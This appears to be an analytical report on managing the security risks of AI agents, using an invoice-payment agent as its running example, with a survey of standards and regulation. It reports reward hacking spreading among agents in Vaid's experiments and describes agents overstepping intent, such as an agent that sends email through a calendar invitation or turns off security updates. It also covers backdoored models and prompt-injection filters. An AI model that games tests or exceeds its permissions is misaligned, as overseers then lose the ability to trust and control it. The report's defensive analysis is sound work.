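Nobody has the data to estimate how likely a model is to be poisoned. An insurer can estimate the chance of a burglary from the number of burglaries in a known number of houses, but there is no such count for poisoned models, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves nothing to count. More testing does not provide the missing estimate, because a poisoned model can pass any number of tests that lack the trigger. An analyst who rates the likelihood of poisoning as "low" is therefore guessing, even though the final rating looks as reliable as any other.

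Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve, warn that the risk probabilities for agents are based on few cases and keep changing because attackers adapt to controls. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning the odds are unknown.

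Multiplying averages also gives the wrong figure when the factors rise together. If 1% of invoices fail and the average invoice is for €1,000, the product is €10 per invoice. But if the failures are all forged invoices for €5,000, the true figure is €50.

### Failures that come together

The worked example did not assume that failures are independent, because averages add up either way. Independence matters for how bad a single month can be. If n is the number of invoices, p the failure rate and ρ the correlation between any two failures, the standard deviation of the monthly number of failures is:

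√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate and no correlation between failures, the standard deviation of monthly failures is about 10, so nearly every month has between 70 and 130 failures. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 100. In the extreme case, all 10,000 payments go wrong together in one month out of a hundred. The average is still 100 failures a month, but with a cap of €5,000 per payment, the bad month could cost €50 million.

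A shared model creates this kind of correlation. If one copy of the invoice agent has a backdoor, they all do, and the same wording is likely to fool them all. It is also likely to fool agents at other companies that use the model. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that adding more agents does not dilute a fault they all share, and they recommend limiting dependence on any single model. Buying a second model may help less than it seems to, because attacks that beat the more resistant models in CAISI's competition often worked on the weaker ones too.

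Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and agents could report the fault instead.

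In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

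This is strong evidence against treating the failures of cooperating agents as independent. Suppose a company has a second agent repeat the first one's work, and each cheats 4% of the time on its own. Both would cheat in about 1 in 625 cases if their failures were independent, but in about 1 in 27 if the second agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing the first one's cheat accepted.

The effect may be smaller in other kinds of work. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden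 tests. The invoice company could similarly keep a payment out of its agents' shared notes until the finance system has confirmed it.

### Limiting the impact instead

A company can limit how much an attack could cost even when nobody can estimate how likely the attack is. If p is the probability of an attack and L is the largest possible loss, the expected loss p × L cannot exceed L. A director can therefore accept the risk without knowing p if the company can afford to lose L.

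OpenAI proposes describing an agent by its reach, its blast radius and the largest effect it can complete before another independent decision.

| Measure | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the agent can access, what it can do there and where it can send data | Invoices, contracts and vendor records; payments; email to suppliers |
| Blast radius | The harm it can still do after all enforced controls | Diverted payments within the limits; disclosure of contracts it may read |
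| Largest completed effect | The worst result before another independent decision | €100,000 in diverted payments |

The €100,000 comes from two controls. The payment service lets the agent send up to €20,000 a day in total to accounts the company first used within the past three months, and holds anything more for approval. Every Friday, an employee checks these payments against the suppliers' statements and decides whether the agent may continue. Over the five working days between checks, the agent can therefore send these accounts up to €100,000 without approval.

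The worked example gave the same figure for a €1,000 cap, but that was an average based on a measured failure rate. The new figure is a maximum that holds even if a criminal writes every word the agent reads. If the employee misses the fraud in the Friday check and a supplier first complains after 21 working days, the maximum rises to €420,000. Neither maximum includes fraud by an established supplier, whom the company can at least identify and sue.

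It makes sense to assess ordinary mistakes by their measured failure rates and attacks by the worst case. Applying the worst case to everything would rule out almost any activity, since even a trusted clerk could do terrible damage. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress testing, which banks already use. Staff start with a loss the company could not survive, say €5 million, and look for any combination of permissions that could produce it.

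Software can estimate the blast radius of individual actions. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes an agent that repairs computer services. For each proposed repair, the software takes every service within reach of the one being repaired, multiplies that service's share of traffic by the chance that the repair would disrupt it, and adds up the results. It then labels the repair low, medium or high by comparing the total with 50 past incidents. About a third of those incidents count as low by design, however much harm they involved, so the label ranks repairs without showing whether any of them is acceptable.

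### Harms without a natural cap

A payment limit works because software can add up losses in euros. An organisation cannot limit disclosure in the same way, because one leaked contract might do no harm or lose the company its largest customer, and nobody can recover the copies. Requiring approval before an agent sends a message only partly solves this. OpenAI notes that it does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

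Slow corruption can cause large losses without breaching any limit. Suppose the payment rule tolerates small differences for freight and rounding, and a false note in the agent's memory leads it to accept an extra 0.5% on every invoice. If the average invoice is €1,000, the organisation overpays by €5 each time, or €600,000 a year across 120,000 invoices.

Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that no amount of spending on detection or reversal can satisfy a strict limit on irreversible harm, so only prevention can. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the action. That assumption fails when a person reads an email before it is sent and can recognise the harm it would cause.

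A cap therefore protects payments well but does little to protect secrets. To protect secrets, the company has to restrict what the agent can access. An agent that can open only the contract for its current job can disclose only that contract. To detect slow corruption, employees can regularly compare prices with records that the agent cannot change. Official advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks makes most sense for the harms that remain after these measures. The decision-maker should see those harms described in words because, as Nagaraj and Lee argue, putting a monetary value on a leaked record hides a value judgement in the figure chosen.

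### Who accepts the risk, and for how long?

The person who accepts the residual risk should have the power to refuse it and should be accountable for any loss. For the invoice agent, this could be the finance director, rather than the team that built the agent, which has an interest in seeing it run, or the model's supplier, which would not lose the money. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) includes a separate form of approval for services that another organisation runs, in which the customer's own official accepts the risk to the customer's information.

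Under this framework, an approval comes with conditions, an end date or a schedule of reviews, and possibly a list of events that reopen it. When a new official takes over, that person has to review the decision and sign it again. The finance director might write:

> The invoice agent may run until 5 March 2027. I accept the risk of losing €100,000 in diverted payments and of disclosing any contract the agent opens for a current job. My approval depends on the daily payment limit and the Friday check, and ends if the model, tools, data sources or permissions change.

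Three months is a judgement, but a much longer period makes little sense when suppliers replace their models several times a year.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Work before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every test of how the agent behaves | Repeat the ordinary tests and the attack tests |
| New tool | The blast radius, especially in combination with existing tools | List the tool's possible effects and test the combinations |
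| New data source | Assumptions about who can put text in front of the agent | Label the source and test attacks through it |
| New permission | The largest completed effect | Recalculate it and ask for a new signature |

For these reviews, NIST tells organisations to reassess only the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results where possible.

Changes are often harder to notice than to review. ISC2 treats an update to a model's weights as a formal system change, but a provider may make one without telling its customers. Updates can also change tools, so the company can block any tool whose description has changed until the tool's owner has reviewed it. It cannot do the same with the agent's saved notes, because they change every day and no director will sign off on every change.

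### Continuous authorisation

NIST's framework already allows ongoing authorisation, in which an official relies on continuous monitoring instead of a fixed end date. In November 2026, an independent researcher proposed letting software adjust an agent's permissions as the evidence changes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes the following process:

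1. A responsible person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority.
2. Software collects evidence, such as test results and monitoring reports, along with the conditions under which each item holds.
3. The software sets aside evidence that has expired or does not fit the present model, tools or circumstances.
4. A written policy determines how much authority the remaining evidence supports, up to the ceiling.
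5. Each change in authority gets a new number, and a gateway rejects any action that the software approved under an old number.

The third step separates evidence that is false or out of date from evidence that is sound but no longer relevant. If the company moves the invoice agent to a new model, the 300 clean tests are still a correct record of the old one. Under this scheme, the agent might be limited to preparing payments for approval until testers have examined the new model.

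Shajari tried the method in simulated share trading. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy at first allowed automatic orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market moved outside the conditions of the earlier tests, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose orders. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. The gateway also refused an order that the software had approved before a cut. A more tolerant policy, given the same evidence, let the agent keep trading at up to $5,000, so the result still depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept.

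Because Shajari developed the framework, the software and the tests together, the results are evidence that the program works as intended, but not that it prevents losses. The method also assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the policy or the gateway, and that nobody has forged or withheld a report. If a provider changes the model without notice, the old test results still appear to apply and the agent keeps its authority. Shajari also describes an attack in which someone creates alarming evidence to make the software take away an agent's authority.

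### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in how well a system performs. It can happen because the model has changed or because suppliers have started using a new invoice format. Besides rerunning the same tests, staff can check a random sample of real payments to catch changes in the work the system receives.

The threshold for investigating is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. Suppose an employee checks 500 payments a month and normally finds five mistakes. If the company investigates whenever the count reaches ten, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate of mistakes doubles, the company has about a 46% chance of missing the change in the first month.

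*CENTRY* proposes continually estimating risk from an agent's observed behaviour, but if the agent's model were poisoned, the estimated risk could fall every month until someone used the trigger.

### Stopping, reversing and restoring

OpenAI divides incident response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning. An organisation has to revoke the agent's access as well as stop its work, since either step alone can leave payments or tokens active. Staff should copy the agent's memory and logs before restarting it, because a restart may erase evidence. OpenAI recommends running drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including ones for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

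How much the company can reverse depends on what the agent did. Staff can cancel a queued payment, and the bank may recover a completed one if staff act quickly, but they cannot recall a contract that a competitor has read. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, the agent is permitted to run a repair automatically only if the software has high confidence that it could undo it, and a person reviews the rest. The invoice company would also need to consider the effects of each change, because restoring an old bank account number in the vendor database is easy but does not recover payments already sent to the false account.

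Restoring a model is harder when nobody knows when it was poisoned. ISC2's guidance calls for backups of models and their training data, but a backup helps only if it predates the poisoning. Suppose the company fine-tunes its model every month, keeps the last twelve versions and discovers a backdoor in the newest. If investigators know the trigger, they can find the first poisoned version by testing one from the middle of the year, then repeatedly halving the period in which the backdoor must have appeared. This takes at most four rounds, provided that every later version kept the backdoor. Each round needs many attempts to trigger the backdoor, because it may not work every time.

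If investigators don't know the trigger, no test can prove that a version is clean. If provenance records show when suspicious data arrived, the company can return to a version from before that date. Without such records, it has to start again from a model and data it has better reason to trust. If the poison was already in the supplier's original model, all twelve versions may contain it.

The company also has to review what the agent did in the meantime, which could be 120,000 payments over a full year. If suppliers' bank details changed 50 times a month, employees could check those 600 changes first, because the payments they affected are the most likely to have gone to a criminal. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours.

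The finance director then has to decide again before the agent runs. The restored model is old, but its tools, documents and instructions are current, and nobody has tested that combination.

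## What do standards and laws require, and what do organisations do?

No law or standard so far settles how safe the finance director's invoice agent has to be. Most official documents on AI security are voluntary, several are still drafts, and the most relevant binding rule does not yet apply.

### The main instruments

NIST is responsible for three of the documents in the table below. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a general method for managing AI risks, from unfair decisions to security. Its Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists security outcomes that many organisations already work towards. NIST's control overlays will adapt SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, to AI systems.

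ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. The last row covers *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

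| Instrument | Poisoning | Variable outputs | Agent identity | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Names it as a common security concern | Asks for evidence that the system is valid and reliable | Nothing specific | No | Version 1.0 published January 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Applies existing outcomes on data and supply chains | Applies existing outcomes on monitoring | Applies existing outcomes on credentials for people and services | No | Preliminary draft issued December 2025 |
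| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Outline for predictive AI limits inputs to trusted sources | No agent text yet | No agent text yet | The SP 800-53 catalogue binds US federal agencies | Outline for one of five planned uses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on data quality and provenance | Testing and monitoring against the organisation's own criteria | Roles for people only | Only through a contract; auditors can certify compliance | Published December 2023 |
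| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers record where and when they obtained public training data | Monitoring for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour | Limits the system's permissions to what it needs | No | Published |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against it "where appropriate" | Consistent performance; accuracy stated in the instructions | Nothing specific | Yes, for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
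| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Names it as a way to manipulate agents | Warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions | A separate identity and keys for each agent | No | Published May 2026 |

None of these documents sets an acceptable failure rate or a minimum number of tests, so a company could follow all of them and approve its agent after 30 tests without a failure.

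A group at Princeton University wants agents in critical infrastructure to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of submissions to NIST. For the invoice agent, this would mean between ten mistakes a month and one every ten months. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%.

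Article 15 is the most explicit of these instruments on poisoning. It covers attempts to manipulate the training data or the ready-made components a developer builds on. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

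Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so Article 15 would not cover the invoice agent even then. It would cover an agent that the same company used to sort job applications. The requirement for consistent performance is ambiguous, but it probably means that accuracy should not decline over the system's life, rather than that the same application must always get the same answer.

The planned overlays would suit the invoice agent better. NIST's concept paper, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists separate use cases for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST published the paper in August 2025, but by late October 2026 the project page offered only the outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Until NIST drafts the agent overlays, each company has to adapt the catalogue itself.

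### Five kinds of risk

The joint guide is the fullest official account of agent security so far. Its authors sort the risks into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | An example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's |
| Design and configuration | The organisation makes insecure choices before launch | An agent relies on permission checks made at start-up |
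| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker steers it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread among connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the error |

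The categories overlap. The agencies discuss poisoned training data under behaviour and stolen agent identities under privilege. They put variable outputs under accountability, because an investigator may not be able to reproduce what an agent did.

In the guide's procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. The scenario combines several ordinary mistakes. The organisation gave the agent broad access to avoid delays and reviewed its permissions only when deploying it. Over time, other agents began accepting the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

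The scenario is invented, so it does not show how often such attacks happen. Much of it could also happen with conventional software, since a procurement program with the same access and an insecure add-on would be dangerous. This supports the agencies' emphasis on familiar controls. They recommend keeping a register of agents, refusing access to any agent not on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. They also recommend that agents prove their identity again before every privileged action and that a person review any request to delete logs.

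Some of the agencies' other recommendations are weaker. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. But agents that run on the same model may all miss the same forged invoice, and Vaid's experiments showed that agents can copy one another's cheating.

The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection. Li and colleagues point out that even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 emails contain an attack, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless emails. It would raise about 219 alarms, only 19 of them real. Staff would have to check every alarm or risk holding up about 200 harmless emails.

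### Only low-risk tasks?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

On a strict reading, this rules out the invoice agent, which moves money and reads confidential contracts. The company could let it prepare payments for an employee to approve, but it would still read the contracts. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility but set no threshold for "low-risk", so two companies could classify the same agent differently.

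The advice also conflicts with other parts of the guide. The guide opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and then recommends controls for high-stakes actions that an organisation following the advice would never let an agent take. Most plausibly, the agencies want organisations to start with low-risk tasks and wait for better standards before going further, but expect many not to wait.

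ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 74% of organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 identity survey were deploying AI systems that need credentials to operate autonomously. SANS, a security training organisation, added that these systems often interact directly with critical infrastructure and data.

The 74% are not necessarily ignoring the agencies' advice, because an agent that books meeting rooms also needs a credential. However, the survey's other results show a large gap between recommended controls and practice.

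| What the agencies recommend | What organisations reported |
|---|---|
| A register of all agents | 5% of security leaders did not know whether they had agents running |
| Credentials that expire when the job is done | 92% did not change machine credentials every 90 days |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Nearly 40% used human approval for agents' actions |
| Isolation of agents | No more than 40% used sandboxing |
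| Full logs of what agents do | No more than 40% used audit trails |

In the survey, 59% of organisations rotated (changed) fewer than half of their non-human identities' credentials each quarter, and 15% did not know their rate. These figures cover all non-human identities, not just agents. According to SANS, teams often avoid rotation because changing a password can break a service that depends on it.

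Even if an organisation rotated its keys every 90 days, a stolen key would work for another 45 days on average, so short-lived tokens would protect agents much better than stricter rotation.

ITPro does not report how many organisations answered the survey or how SANS recruited them. A figure of 40% would have a margin of sampling error of about seven percentage points with 200 respondents and about three with 1,000. Recruitment could matter more, because people who answer a security trainer's survey are probably more interested in security than most. Practice elsewhere may therefore be worse.

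The 40% ceiling may also refer to all organisations rather than only those with agents, in which case up to 54% of the organisations with agents could be using a given safeguard. An organisation that sandboxes one agent out of fifty may still have answered yes. The survey is reasonable evidence that these safeguards are far from universal, but it can't show how well any particular agent is protected.

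### Should old frameworks cover agents?

The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. They argue that an AI system is still an IT system, which runs on ordinary hardware and networks and faces many of the usual attacks. If the company has a single framework, the same staff can manage access, monitoring and incidents for both the invoice agent and the payment service it uses. With separate frameworks, somebody would have to decide which framework applies when an attack spreads from the agent to the payment service, or the other way round.

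According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, adapting the SP 800-53 controls is less work than starting again because many organisations already use them and have staff and procedures for checking that they work.

Others argue that agents break assumptions behind these frameworks. In January, NIST's CAISI invited views on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive replies. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was to add agent-specific material to existing frameworks. Trade associations mostly wanted this material to be voluntary. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer.

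Anthropic (2026) made one of the most detailed cases that something is missing. It argued that NIST's security guidance considers outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse AI, but has no category for an agent that does harm while working normally and within its permissions. Anthropic gave three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.
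- An agent without access to email sends a message anyway by writing it into a calendar invitation.
- An agent that may not open the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

Anthropic pointed out that NIST's incident response guidance describes an incident as occurring "without lawful authority", and that all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. An agent with valid permission to use a calendar arguably has that authority. NIST's draft guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm. An early draft of its generative AI guidance listed badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version did not.

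The gap exists but is narrower than Anthropic suggests. US law also counts a violation of an organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies as an incident, so a company could cover the salary example by forbidding such inferences. In the older theory, working out salaries from permitted records is the aggregation problem, and information-flow control could block the calendar message by checking who will be able to read it. But a policy covers only what its writers anticipated, and agents are useful partly because they find unexpected ways to complete tasks.

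Other submissions locate the problem in the agent's own behaviour. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but argues that they were not designed for the risks of the model and its harness. It calls for fixed rules to be supplemented by defences that can reason about an agent's behaviour. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, says that organisations have to trust an agent's judgement as well as its ability to carry out instructions, and that there are no mature frameworks for this. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an attacker.

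Treating unreliability as a security problem would change how companies handle incidents. At present, a company might refer an agent's mistaken payment to the accounts team and a fraudulent one to the security team. If the same weakness in the agent caused both, neither team would see the whole pattern.

Even Li and colleagues, who argue that agents change basic security assumptions, want to keep the principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. For access control, Li and colleagues suggest starting with ordinary roles and adding a limit on the total risk an agent may take. The invoice agent's €20,000 daily limit on payments to new accounts is a simple version of such a limit.

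*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's own analysis of the replies. It found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back their adoption, and that the basic principles still apply but need adapting. This is useful evidence of what interested parties want, but many of them sell agents or security products, and their agreement doesn't show that adapted frameworks will work.

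Hardly anyone wants to discard the existing frameworks, but people disagree about how much to rewrite them and how soon. Anthropic opposes rules that prescribe particular designs, because developers do not yet know which designs will prove safest. It asks NIST for shared definitions and better ways to measure security.

In October, NIST and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices extend the older incident guidance that Anthropic had criticised, but they are for leading AI developers and cover only incidents during training and evaluation. They would not help the company if its invoice agent harmed somebody in daily use without bypassing any control.

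### What happened to the banks' model guidance

Banking shows how hard it can be to fit agents into an existing framework. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, became the standard reference for how banks test and oversee the models they use for lending and other decisions.

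On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

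The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, but not an agent that sends payments. Two weeks later, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of such systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The regulators also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the request was still only planned in July.

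The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework covers generative and agentic AI but creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Among other things, examiners may consider whether a bank limits an agent's permissions, keeps records that let it reconstruct important actions, and can suspend the agent or reverse what it did.

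The framework has four illustrative risk levels, which depend largely on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, according to an OCC example cited in Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). A bank's version of the invoice agent would probably rank high, since the law firm lists payment agents among the uses that examiners may look at more closely.

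In their joint guide, the cybersecurity agencies advise against using agents for anything risky, while the OCC accepts that banks may do so and asks whether their controls match the consequences. The OCC's questions are more useful than the guide's advice to a company that has already decided to use a payment agent. But they do not show how much testing is enough, and they apply only to the institutions the OCC supervises.

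In the wider dispute, the OCC sides with those who would extend existing frameworks. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Yet the OCC had to write a separate document for these systems seven months after leaving them out of the general guidance.

### What security professionals have to know

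ISC2 has likewise spread AI across all eight subject areas of its CISSP professional exam instead of creating a separate one. Data poisoning comes under asset security, and agents' identities and permissions come under access management. Candidates must also know about attack testing for AI systems and monitoring for drift.

From September 2026, ISC2's entry-level exam also covers how to manage bots and service accounts from creation to removal. This should help with the forgotten accounts and unchanged keys in the SANS survey, but an exam can't fix the fear of an outage that leads many organisations to leave keys unchanged.
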